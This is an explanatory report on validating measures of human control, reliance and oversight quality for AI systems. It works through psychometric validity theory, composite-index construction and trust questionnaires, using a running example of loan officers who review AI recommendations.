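# Validating measures of human control, reliance and oversight quality in AI systems

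## What these measures claim, and what it means to validate one

Many organisations that use AI for consequential decisions keep a person in place to catch the system's mistakes. Researchers, companies and regulators now try to measure how much control that person has, how much they rely on the system, and how many of its errors they stop. Validating such a measure means finding out whether it measures what its users think it does, and whether it can support the decisions they want to base on it. Psychologists have argued about how to do this for about a century, mostly in relation to school exams, personality scales and hiring tests, and the vocabulary of validation comes from their work.

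Suppose an AI system at a bank reads each loan application and recommends approving or declining it, with a short reason. A loan officer sees the recommendation next to the applicant's file and accepts or overrules it, 200 times a week. She is an operator because she does the lending work with the AI, and an overseer because the bank counts on her to stop bad recommendations. Her actual control is her power to change what the system does, together with the knowledge she needs to use that power well. If the overrule button works but the screen hides the applicant's debts, she has the power but lacks the knowledge. Her felt control, meaning her sense of being in charge, may still be high.

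The most careful recent definition of human oversight is in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Most importantly for measurement, the framework defines effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe the harms become. A loan officer may attend every training course, read every file and feel in charge, but her oversight is ineffective if the bank does applicants as much harm as it would have without her.

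In this framework, the officer can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, she takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she spots a bad recommendation and decides whether to overrule it. Synergy requires her to intervene on bad recommendations and accept good ones well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

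Synergy depends on reliance, which people often confuse with trust. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is the behaviour of following or using its output. An officer who distrusts the system may still accept every recommendation because overruling one means filling in a form. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, though some researchers dispute that definition.

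### Four ways to get a number

If the bank wants to know whether its officers oversee well, the cheapest method is a questionnaire. A recent example is *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), in which 193 people wrote prompts meant to draw false or ungrounded answers out of chatbots, then responded to ten statements about the output on a five-point scale. A formula turns the ten responses into one score between −1 and +1 for perceived reliability, meaning how accurate, traceable, coherent, honestly presented and correctable a reader judges the output to be.

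The bank could measure behaviour more directly with an experiment. It would take old applications for which a panel of experts has settled the right answer, let each officer decide alone, then show her the AI's recommendation and let her decide again. One common behavioural score, relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which she switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.

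The bank's software also logs live work. Anyone with access to the logs can easily compute an officer's override rate, the share of recommendations she overrules, across every case she has handled. But the logs don't record the correct decision for each case.

Finally, the bank can build a composite index, perhaps weighting a questionnaire at 40%, the override rate at 30% and completed training at 30%, and report that a branch has an "oversight quality" of 78 out of 100. Of the four measures, a composite usually comes with the largest claim and the least direct evidence.

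### Steady scores with the wrong meaning

In each case the bank has a score but wants to measure a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Trust and oversight quality are both constructs, and nobody can observe either one directly.

Reliability is the consistency of a score when the measurement is repeated over different items, trials, occasions or raters. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of the score. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 recommendations each week, 20 of which are wrong, and overrules exactly those 20. A colleague with an identical workload overrules 20 sound recommendations and accepts all 20 wrong ones. Both have an override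 rate of 10% every week, so the rate is very consistent. But using it to measure oversight quality would rank the two as equals, even though the loan officer removes every error and her colleague doubles the number from 20 to 40.

Real instruments have a milder version of this problem. Müller and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .87 for their scale, which is high. Alpha moves towards 1 as people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. But they did not check whether any chatbot answer was true, and nobody has yet compared the scale with an objective measure of hallucination. Participants rated factual accuracy (0.34) above the traceability of sources (0.18) and the honesty of presentation (0.09), but the data can't show whether the chatbots were actually better at accuracy. Müller and colleagues are open about these limits and claim only to measure perception. A bank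 that took high scores as proof that its model was accurate, or that its officers could spot errors, would be making a new claim that needs new evidence.

### Validating an interpretation

In the early 1950s, psychologists could validate a test by correlating its scores with a criterion such as later job performance. Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases where this method fails because no available criterion is good enough to define the quality being measured. Oversight quality is one of these cases. For example, loan defaults are an inadequate criterion for the quality of human oversight of AI lending decisions, because people default when they fall ill or lose their jobs, and applicants whom the bank wrongly refused never get the chance to repay.

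Their answer was to treat the meaning of a score as a hypothesis and test it with several kinds of evidence. They imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology examination. That coefficient is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the investigator needs more evidence to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In the example, the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These weak correlations matter as much as the others because they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

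They also explain how a field can start with a poor criterion and end with a good measure. People first judged temperature by touch. They accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, then found that it was more consistent and fit physical laws that touch could never have revealed. Eventually, nobody checked thermometers against touch. Measures of oversight are still at the early stage, where experts' opinions of who oversees well may be a reasonable starting point, provided that nobody treats them as the final standard. Psychology's record is discouraging. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers followed the 1955 advice through, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

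In an influential 1989 chapter, Samuel Messick combined the separate kinds of validity into one overall judgement about the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. On this view, validity is a property of an interpretation, not of the test itself. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the field's main professional code, takes the same view and rules out the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the *Standards*' definition for treating interpretation and use as one idea. Evidence that the bank's override rate helps a manager spot officers who need training therefore does not support using the same rate to set bonuses or to prove to a regulator that oversight works.

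*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turned this view into a working method, which is to state every inference between the observed performance and the decision, then examine each one. Suppose the bank inserts 40 faulty recommendations into an officer's queue over a month, she stops 34 of them, and the bank wants to let her work without a second reviewer. Getting from her performance to that decision takes four inferences.

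1. Scoring: her button presses become a catch rate of 85%. This assumes that all 40 planted errors really were errors, and that she overruled them because of the fault and not for some unrelated reason.
2. Generalisation: the 85% holds for other planted errors and other months. With only 40 trials, a 95% confidence interval already runs from about 71% to 93%, before anyone asks whether the month was typical.
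3. Extrapolation: she catches real errors about as well as planted ones. Real errors may be rarer and subtler.
4. Decision: a person who catches that share of real errors may work alone. This needs a cut-off, and a view of what a missed error costs.

Kane counts an interpretation as valid when its author has stated it clearly and supported it with suitable evidence, and as not valid when it is vague or rests on doubtful assumptions. Writing out the chain tends to expose gaps that are not visible in the score. Here, an officer who overruled every recommendation would score 100%. To support its argument, the bank therefore also needs her false-refusal rate, the share of sound recommendations she overrules, which the planted-error test does not measure.

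### Where the evidence comes from

Three American bodies publish the *Standards* together: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition is still current, and their official download page, *Open Access files*, has no newer edition in English. In June 2024 the three bodies appointed a committee to revise the text, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a session on revising the foundations, the part that contains the validity chapter. AERA and NCME also told members to expect major changes to the chapters on applications, including workplace testing. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues found in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*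 that some members want the new edition to cover AI and machine learning.

The 2014 text sorts validity evidence into five sources. The planted-error test can serve for all of them.

Evidence from content is about how well the test material matches the construct. If the AI system makes most of its errors on self-employed applicants but the bank plants only arithmetic slips, the catch rate doesn't measure how often reviewers catch the system's usual errors. Lending experts can sort the planted errors by type and compare them with the errors found in audits.

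Evidence from response processes is about how people reach their answers. An officer might catch planted errors by reading the file, or she might notice that planted cases always arrive at nine in the morning. Response times, screen recordings and interviews can show which she did. The same check applies to how graders reach their scores.

Internal structure concerns whether the parts of a test relate to one another as the construct implies. Using one catch rate for all kinds of error assumes that officers who are good at finding one kind are generally good at finding the others. If they are not, the bank needs several scores. For questionnaires, the usual tool is factor analysis, which identifies groups of items that vary together.

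Relations to other variables cover most of what Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. Later audits should show that officers with high catch rates let fewer faulty decisions through, and catch rates should correlate only weakly with, for example, typing speed.

Evidence about consequences is the contested source. Suppose officers learn about the planted errors, grow nervous and begin to refuse sound applicants. The *Standards* count this harm against validity only if someone can trace it to a fault in the score, either because the score misses part of the construct or because it picks up something outside it. That is easy to do here, because a catch rate alone leaves out half of what good oversight requires. If officers merely resented the test, the bank might drop it for that reason, but the interpretation of the scores would still be valid.

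Each link in the argument needs whichever of these sources of evidence bear on it, and strong support for one link does not make up for weak support for another. Müller and colleagues report evidence on content, response processes and internal structure for their scale, which is respectable for a new instrument. This evidence leaves open how the scale relates to objective measures, which is what a safety team would most want to know.

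### The rival view: does the attribute exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think the whole tradition is mistaken. For a test to be valid for measuring an attribute, they require only that the attribute exists and that variation in it causes variation in the scores. As Hood (2009) explains in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, this makes validity a property of the test, whereas Messick had made it a property of inferences.

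Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, object to combining three different questions in one judgment of validity. Whether a test measures what it should is a question of truth, whether anyone has good grounds to believe so is a question of evidence, and whether people ought to use the test is a question of ethics and politics. They see no way to combine the answers into a single verdict, because strength on one question cannot make up for weakness on another. A precise measure, for example, does not excuse a bad purpose. A more recent article, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, also argues for a separation, but between evaluating a theory about a construct and validating a test.

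If Borsboom and colleagues are right, the bank would have to say what sort of thing "oversight quality" is before collecting any correlations. A trusting attitude is a plausible cause of answers to a questionnaire, and an officer's skill at noticing errors is a plausible cause of her catch rate. Oversight quality as Gaube and colleagues describe it seems different, because it depends on people, software, staffing and authority together, and they judge it by its results. It may be a useful summary of many causes without being a single attribute that causes anything. In that case, the composite index would fail as a measurement. A branch can raise its score of 78 by sending everyone on a course, even if nothing else about its oversight has changed.

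The research would change too, because Borsboom and colleagues want validation studies to examine how the attribute produces the score rather than look for support in the attribute's relations with other attributes. For the catch rate, this suggests experiments in which researchers give officers training that improves their ability to recognise faulty recommendations, then test whether the catch rate rises and trace how. A correlation with audit results would still be useful to the bank, but it would no longer be direct evidence of validity. The compliance file would need two separate statements, one on whether the score measures the attribute and another on whether the bank is right to act on the score.

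A drawback of this view is that many scores in daily use could not be called valid. Borsboom and Wijsen concede that it is hard to name the one thing that most educational tests measure, but argue that this is no reason to relax the definition. In practice, the two camps are also closer than the polemics suggest, since under the *Standards* consequences already bear on validity only when they result from a defect in the score. Kane's chain is more useful to someone deciding whether to act on an oversight score, because it extends to the decision itself. But its extrapolation link often depends on the assumption that some stable attribute carries over from the test to the job, and Borsboom's question is the right one to ask about that assumption.

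## Defining the construct and combining indicators into an index

Before the bank can test an oversight score, it has to write down what the score should cover. Collecting content evidence takes five steps: state the construct, list what belongs to it, map each indicator to a part, find the parts that no indicator measures, and ask experts how relevant each indicator is. If the bank skips the first two steps and starts from the data its software already logs, it will probably end up using an override rate as its measure of oversight quality.

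### Stating the construct

The word "oversight" covers several quantities that can move in different directions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper about using AI to do AI research, separates oversight capacity (expertise, staff, monitoring tools) from the oversight people achieve and the oversight the work requires. The gap between the oversight required and the oversight achieved matters most. Suppose a bank doubles its number of reviewers and in the same month lets its AI system recommend mortgages as well as car loans. Capacity has risen, and so would a score built from headcount and training hours, but the gap may have widened.

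The bank must also decide who counts as an overseer. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to do the lending work and oversee the system at the same time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer more narrowly, as someone who can step in without being a necessary link in every decision, and does not count rubber-stamping outputs as meaningful oversight. The loan officer who has to accept or overrule 200 recommendations a week is a necessary link. Either definition is workable, but under the narrower one the bank should test her supervisor, who watches the flow of decisions and can halt it, because the officer's own catch rate does not measure oversight.

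Sometimes a score does not measure any part of the construct it is named for. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026) describes a healthcare scheme that rates an AI model on accuracy, precision and similar metrics, then assigns closer human involvement to models that perform worse. The scheme does not measure whether those humans catch the model's mistakes.

### Listing the parts

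In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) conclude that to reduce a risk reliably, a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If the bank's back office restores the AI's recommendation whenever an officer overrules it, her override is also a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means she knows enough to see the risk and pick an action that reduces it. Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests, which may not be true of an officer whose bonus depends on the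 number of loans she closes.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they count it as a help in meeting the conditions rather than as one of them. They likewise treat training, time pressure, job design and thirteen other factors as things that help or hinder. This distinction is useful for sorting indicators, because a training record describes a possible cause of good oversight rather than a part of it.

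The four conditions concern what the overseer needs, while the three forms of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues describe (handover, error detection and synergy) concern what she and the system achieve. Sterz and colleagues ask only for "sufficient" power and knowledge, and how much is sufficient depends on the form of effectiveness. A handover requires the overseer to know only that the system has stopped working, while synergy requires her to know when it is right and she is wrong.

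Gaube and colleagues also divide the knowledge an overseer needs more finely. The relevant information has to be available, she has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. An applicant's debts may be missing from the screen, overlooked among sixty other fields, or noticed but misread. Each problem needs a different fix, and a single rating of "understanding" would not show which one the bank has.

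### Mapping the indicators

The table pairs each part with an indicator the bank could use and marks whether three common measures reach it.

| Part | Possible indicator | Override rate | Trust scale | Stop-button check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Share of overrules that change the final decision | Partly | No | Partly |
| Available information | Audit of case screens for missing fields | No | No | No |
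| Noticing and interpreting | Officers name the fault in a planted case | No | No | No |
| Self-control | Catch rate late in a shift compared with early | No | No | No |
| Fitting intentions | Review of bonuses and conflicting duties | No | No | No |
| Handover | Timed drill with the system switched off | No | No | Partly |
| Error detection | Catch rate and false-refusal rate | No | No | No |
| Synergy | Accuracy of officer and system together, against each alone | No | No | No |

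The override rate does not measure whether officers overrule the right cases. A trust scale measures nothing in the table's rows, because an attitude may influence oversight without being part of it. A stop-button check establishes that a control exists. In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast such checklist items with studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them accurately.

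*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that AI models write and test, comes closer to a full mapping. It assesses time by comparing the median review time with the time available, information by auditing decision records for missing fields, and independent judgement by counting how often reviewers record their own view before seeing the machine's. It also compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, so that a reviewer who never overrides a machine with known errors stands out. This is an improvement on the override rate alone, but it would not distinguish between the two loan officers described earlier, whose override rates both match the system's error rate. The planted faults in the same scheme would distinguish between them. None of the indicators covers the reviewer's intentions.

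*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, found no validated scale for individuals that directly tests all the behaviours the review lists for supervising AI agents. The review calls this skill "agentic operational competence" and treats it as a hypothesis that instrument developers still have to test.

A driving study shows how a plausible indicator can fail to capture the part of a construct it is meant to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) starts from four properties of meaningful human control. This principle holds that an automated system should respond to the relevant human reasons and that people should be able to trace responsibility for its behaviour to a person. One property requires that humans have the ability and authority to control the outcome. To keep the survey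 short, the researchers covered this property with a single rating of whether drivers felt they had sufficient control. They acknowledge that their questions capture only isolated aspects of each property.

Twenty-four people then drove a simulator in which the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist once in every automated trial. The researchers had predicted 15 links between the ratings and the driving data but found only one: drivers who fought the steering wheel more felt less understood by the car. Drivers also reported more control in trials where they reacted more slowly to the failure, the opposite of the prediction. The sample was small and came from one university, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Even so, a bank should not fill the row for causal power with felt control without checking felt control against behaviour.

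### Asking experts

Once the list and the mapping exist, a panel can judge each indicator. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the usual statistic in 1975. Each expert calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *n* of *N* experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio ranges from −1, when no expert calls the item essential, to +1, when all do, and is 0 when exactly half do. If eight of ten experts call "share of overrules that change the final decision" essential, its ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. If only four say the same of "completed annual training", that item's ratio is −0.2.

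The item's ratio of 0.6 falls just short of the 0.62 minimum in Lawshe's table for ten experts. The minimum is high because the panel is small. If all ten experts decided by coin toss, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time.

A more serious limit of the ratio is that experts can rate only the indicators the bank shows them, so a list that omits error detection can still earn high marks on every item. The bank should therefore ask the panel to describe how oversight fails before showing them any indicators. It should also choose the panel carefully, because branch managers may forget problems that auditors see weekly, and people who handle complaints from refused applicants will think of others.

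### Effects and ingredients

The next step is to decide how the indicators relate to the attribute. In a reflective measure, the items are effects of one attribute. If an officer's skill at spotting income errors causes her to catch planted ones, her results on 40 planted income errors all reflect that skill and should rise and fall together. Dropping five of the errors would make the test somewhat less precise but would not change what it measures.

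In a formative measure, the indicators make up the attribute. Socio-economic status is the standard example. Researchers combine income, education and occupation, though a person's income can rise without any change in their education. Oversight quality seems to be formative too. A branch can have excellent screens but give its officers no authority to overrule, and officers with full authority may still notice nothing. The indicators need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the total means.

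Internal consistency, which Cronbach's alpha measures, is therefore a sensible check on a reflective measure but the wrong one for a formative index. Suppose that across the bank's branches, authority and information correlate at 0.8, while detection correlates with neither. For standardised scores, alpha is 0.52. An analyst who follows the routine advice to delete the item that lowers alpha will remove detection. Alpha then rises to 0.89, which makes the index look better even though it no longer measures whether anyone catches errors.

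Formative indices need different checks. Each component should be individually reliable, the set should cover the construct, and the total should relate to outcomes such as harm to applicants. A formative index can also include reflective measures. For example, the bank might measure detection reflectively, with many planted errors of one type, and use the result as one component. Borsboom and colleagues would call that index a summary at best, so the bank has to justify its choice of each component and weight.

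### How the formula changes the ranking

Consider two branches with scores between 0 and 1 on authority, information and detection.

| | Authority | Information | Detection | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| Site B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The arithmetic mean puts Site A first, while the geometric mean (here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) and the minimum both put Site B first. The rankings differ even though the data are the same, because a strength can fully make up for a weakness in the arithmetic mean, only partly in the geometric mean, and not at all in the minimum.

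The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean should depend on the construct. Sterz and colleagues count an overseer as effective only if she meets all four conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an average that lets authority make up for missing knowledge. The bank can also base the choice on how the work is done. Suppose the scores are success rates at successive steps. At Site A, the screen shows the fault in 90% of bad recommendations, officers notice 10% of the faults they could see, and 90% of their overrules take effect. Site A therefore stops 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 8%, of bad recommendations. Site B stops 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The geometric mean always ranks sites in the same order as this product, while the arithmetic mean here ranks Site A above Site B, even though Site A stops far fewer errors.

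A single zero component makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts often add a small constant to each component. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a formula with such a constant and warns that the result depends on it. For a branch with components of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the formula gives 0.20 with a constant of 0.01 and 0.42 with a constant of 0.1.

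Combining the components also requires choosing weights. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in 2008. It covers equal weights, weights derived statistically from correlations in the data, and weights set by people, such as experts asked to divide 100 points among the components. Deriving weights from correlations would repeat the mistake with alpha, because an important component can be uncorrelated with the others. The handbook also points out that the weights in an average determine how much of a gain on one component makup for a loss on another. With equal weights, a branch that loses 0.1 on detection and gains 0.1 on authority keeps the same score.

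The handbook recommends two related checks. Uncertainty analysis varies the doubtful choices together and records how much the scores and ranks move. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that movement each choice causes. In the example, suppose authority and information split the weight not given to detection equally. Site A then leads on the arithmetic mean until detection carries more than 37.5% of the weight, not far above an equal share of 33.3%. On the geometric mean, Site B takes the lead once detection carries more than about 18%. If the bank draws weights at random, with every possible mix equally likely, Site A ranks first in about 61% of the draws on the arithmetic mean and about a third on the geometric mean. A league table that put Site A first without reporting this would be misleading, because Site A's lead depends on the choice of formula.

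The bank should therefore choose the rule before it sees the results. The healthcare scheme described above allows a worst-case rule, a key-metric rule, an average or any other documented method. If users can choose the rule after seeing the results, they can get either a low or a medium risk rating from the same results.

### Three recent indices

Several authors proposed oversight or control indices in 2026, and their evidence is thin.

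Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose an Agentic Oversight Index for personal AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The formula is AOI = *U* − λ*P*, where *U* is the net value the agent delivers, compressed to between −1 and 1, *P* is the human work of supervising it relative to doing the task without an agent, and λ is the weight given to that work. At a given level of value, more oversight always lowers the score. This suits an index meant to reward agents that need less routine supervision, but it measures the burden of oversight, not its quality.

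With λ = 0.5 and a *U* of 0.70, careful review with a burden of 0.40 scores 0.50, while rubber-stamping with a burden of 0.05 scores 0.675. Careful review scores higher only if the errors it prevents raise *U* enough to offset its extra burden. This is hard for an agent that already delivers a lot, because the squeezing leaves *U* little room to rise. Raising net value from two to three times the reference scale lifts *U* from 0.964 to 0.995, which offsets a burden of only 0.06. Wu and colleagues describe their detailed formulas as illustrative and report no data.

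Chirgwin's *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes a Human Authority Index for mining and other high-risk industries. The index combines decision clarity (who may decide what, and when to override), cognitive sustainability (whether operators can keep up with the demands over time) and psychosocial safety. Psychosocial safety includes perceived control, so operators' feeling of control can raise a score that users will read as a measure of their authority. Weights vary with the setting, which may suit each site but makes scores hard to compare across sites. The evidence is a literature review and a hypothetical mine with a good and a bad configuration. The 34% rise in near-miss reports after a redesign is part of that hypothetical, not an empirical finding. Chirgwin names empirical validation as a priority for future research.

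The most informative of the three is the Meaningful Human Control score in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026). It rates state cyber systems on the deploying state's ability to understand them (25% of the weight), predict them (25%), override them (30%), intervene in time (10%) and audit them afterwards (10%). The pass mark is 0.875 when the target most likely to be civilian has an 85% chance of being civilian. Eleven documented operations score between 0.19 and 0.66, and a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scores 0.91.

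Nayak and colleagues test their index more thoroughly than most authors do. They show that a system with 0.60 on override and perfect marks on every other component still passes with an overall score of 0.88, although their reasoning requires about 0.93 on override. They therefore require a separate check on each component. When they vary the weight on override from 15% to 45%, the pass mark only moves between 0.86 and 0.89, and every documented operation still fails. The one pass, by a hypothetical system, is fragile because subtracting 0.05 from each of the system's ratings lowers its overall score to 0.86.

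They also had three separate instances of a language model score all twelve cases from the written criteria. Agreement was very high (an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but all three scored the hypothetical system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. Instances of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The authors specified a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set the weights but have not yet run it. They also cite their definition's exclusion of three other incidents as evidence of discriminant validity. But they never scored those incidents, so the exclusions can't show that the score distinguishes control from anything else.

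None of the three proposals tests whether systems or sites with better scores do less harm.

### One number or a profile

A single index lets a bank compare 300 branches, set a target and hold a named manager to it. A manager with eight separate scores can always point to the best one, and a board that reads all eight will weigh them anyway, privately and inconsistently. An index with published weights at least lets others dispute those judgements.

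The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which is designed to compare countries, illustrates this point. It went through an independent statistical pre-audit and a robustness assessment of the kind the OECD and JRC handbook recommends. These checks made the ranking more dependable, but the methodology states that the index does not assess whether countries' measures achieve their aims, and it advises reading the scores alongside the underlying evidence.

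A profile of separate scores suits repair and safety decisions better than a single index. The manager can see from Site A's detection score of 0.1 that she should start with detection, which she couldn't learn from the overall score of 0.63.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes that evaluators base the weights on the intended use, publish them in advance and test plausible alternatives. It also proposes reporting every component, applying minimum requirements that high scores elsewhere cannot offset, and treating the composite as a secondary summary. If the minimum for detection were 0.5, Site A would fail under any formula, and the bank could use the index to compare the branches that pass.

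## Questionnaires on trust and felt control

A bank with 300 branches can ask every loan officer how much they trust the AI system and how much in control of it they feel, and have the answers within a week. A good average on either question is not evidence of good oversight, though people can easily mistake it for that. The attitudes are also harder to measure than they seem, because each standard test covers only part of what is needed.

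### From statements to a scale

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) built a scale to measure how well users feel they can predict what a system will do. They asked 40 people what it means to understand or predict an AI system, then wrote 60 candidate statements. Six experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity, and the researchers cut the list to 40 statements.

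Schuff and colleagues then ran cognitive interviews, which test how respondents read the items. Twenty people looked at the output of an imaginary classifier and rated each statement from 1 to 7. They also restated each statement in their own words and explained in writing how they had chosen their rating. Some described a neutral opinion but had picked 5, although the midpoint was 4. The researchers therefore added a verbal label to every point of the scale, then interviewed five more people.

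Statistics on the finished scores would probably not have revealed this problem. If everyone who feels neutral picks 5, the averages are too high but the correlations between items barely change. A bank could have a similar problem with the item "I am in control of the system". One officer may take it to mean that she has permission to overrule the system, another that she can keep up with the queue. Interviews would reveal the two readings, but not whether a questionnaire's items measure a single attitude.

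### Factor analysis

Researchers look at the correlations between items to find out whether the items measure the same attitude. If officers who call the AI dependable also tend to call it reliable, both answers may come from one underlying attitude, which the analysis represents as a factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. With one factor and standardised scores, two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The model fits well if such products are close to the correlations in the data.

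Exploratory factor analysis looks for a structure without assigning items to factors in advance. The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep, and the rules for deciding often give different answers. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) analysed 103 items. One common rule suggested eight factors and another six, but they kept two because a plot of the factors' sizes levelled off after the second.

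Confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure that the researcher has fixed beforehand, ideally using data from new respondents. Three measures of fit are common. The RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the SRMR is roughly the average gap between observed and predicted correlations. The CFI compares the model with one in which no items correlate. Usual targets are an RMSEA below .06, an SRMR of at most .08 and a CFI of at least .95.

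Good fit in a factor analysis supports grouping the items together but doesn't show what they have in common. Twelve positive statements about an AI system might form one factor because respondents trust the system, because they like it, or because they want to please whoever is asking.

### Alpha and omega

A high Cronbach's alpha does not show that a questionnaire's items measure the same thing, though researchers often cite it as a sign that they do. For example, a questionnaire could have six items on whether the AI is accurate and six on whether the override button works. If items within each set correlate at 0.7 and items from different sets do not correlate, alpha for the 12-item total is still 0.85, because alpha depends on the number of items and their average correlation.

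McDonald's omega uses the loadings from a factor model, so it doesn't need alpha's assumption that every item reflects the construct equally well. It has two main versions. Omega total is the share of variance in the total score that comes from all the common factors, which is 0.93 in this example. Omega hierarchical is the share that comes from one general factor shared by every item. This share is 0 in the example, so the total score does not measure any single thing.

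Something like this may happen with real scales. In a study of 200 people, Schuff and colleagues used a five-item trustworthiness scale with an alpha of .78 and an omega total of .83, but an omega hierarchical of only .10. They describe its reliability as adequate. Omega hierarchical is hard to estimate from five items, so the .10 may be far off, but anyone treating the total score as a measure of one attitude should first check that it is. None of these coefficients shows whether people would give the same answers a week later.

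### Measurement invariance

Officers in one region may score lower on trust than officers elsewhere because they trust the system less. They may also score lower because their manager told them always to be wary of software, so they agree with "I am wary of the system" however much they trust it. Measurement invariance means that items work the same way across groups, systems or occasions. Researchers test for it by fitting the same factor model to each group under increasingly strict conditions.

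1. The same items belong to the same factors in every group.
2. The loadings are equal, so a given change in trust moves each item by the same amount. Researchers need this to compare how trust relates to other variables.
3. The intercepts are equal too, so people with the same level of trust give the same average answer to each item. This is needed for comparing group averages.

The wary officers would fail the third condition. But if their manager's advice had shifted each answer in proportion to its item's loading, the test would count the shift as a real difference in trust.

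Even the first condition can fail. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) reports 14 items in two dimensions for trust before people used a product, but 11 items in three dimensions for trust afterwards. A bank that used a single total score both before and after use could not be sure that a higher score meant more trust.

### The trust scale of Jian and colleagues

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research. Its 12 items were written for automation in general. Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the negative items and average all 12. But Spain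 and colleagues found two factors in 2008, and the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) warns that a single score conflates them.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test so far, a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI behaved well in one video and failed in the other. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or claimed that the sky is brown, and the car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

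The 2,970 completed questionnaires did not fit the original one-factor model.

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | at most .08 | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | at least .95 | .887 | .952 |

A two-factor model, with trust and distrust as separate factors, fits much better than a one-factor model, though not well by every measure. Its RMSEA of .103 misses the researchers' own target and is just above .10, the cutoff for unacceptable fit in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026). The evidence against one factor is therefore stronger than the evidence for two.

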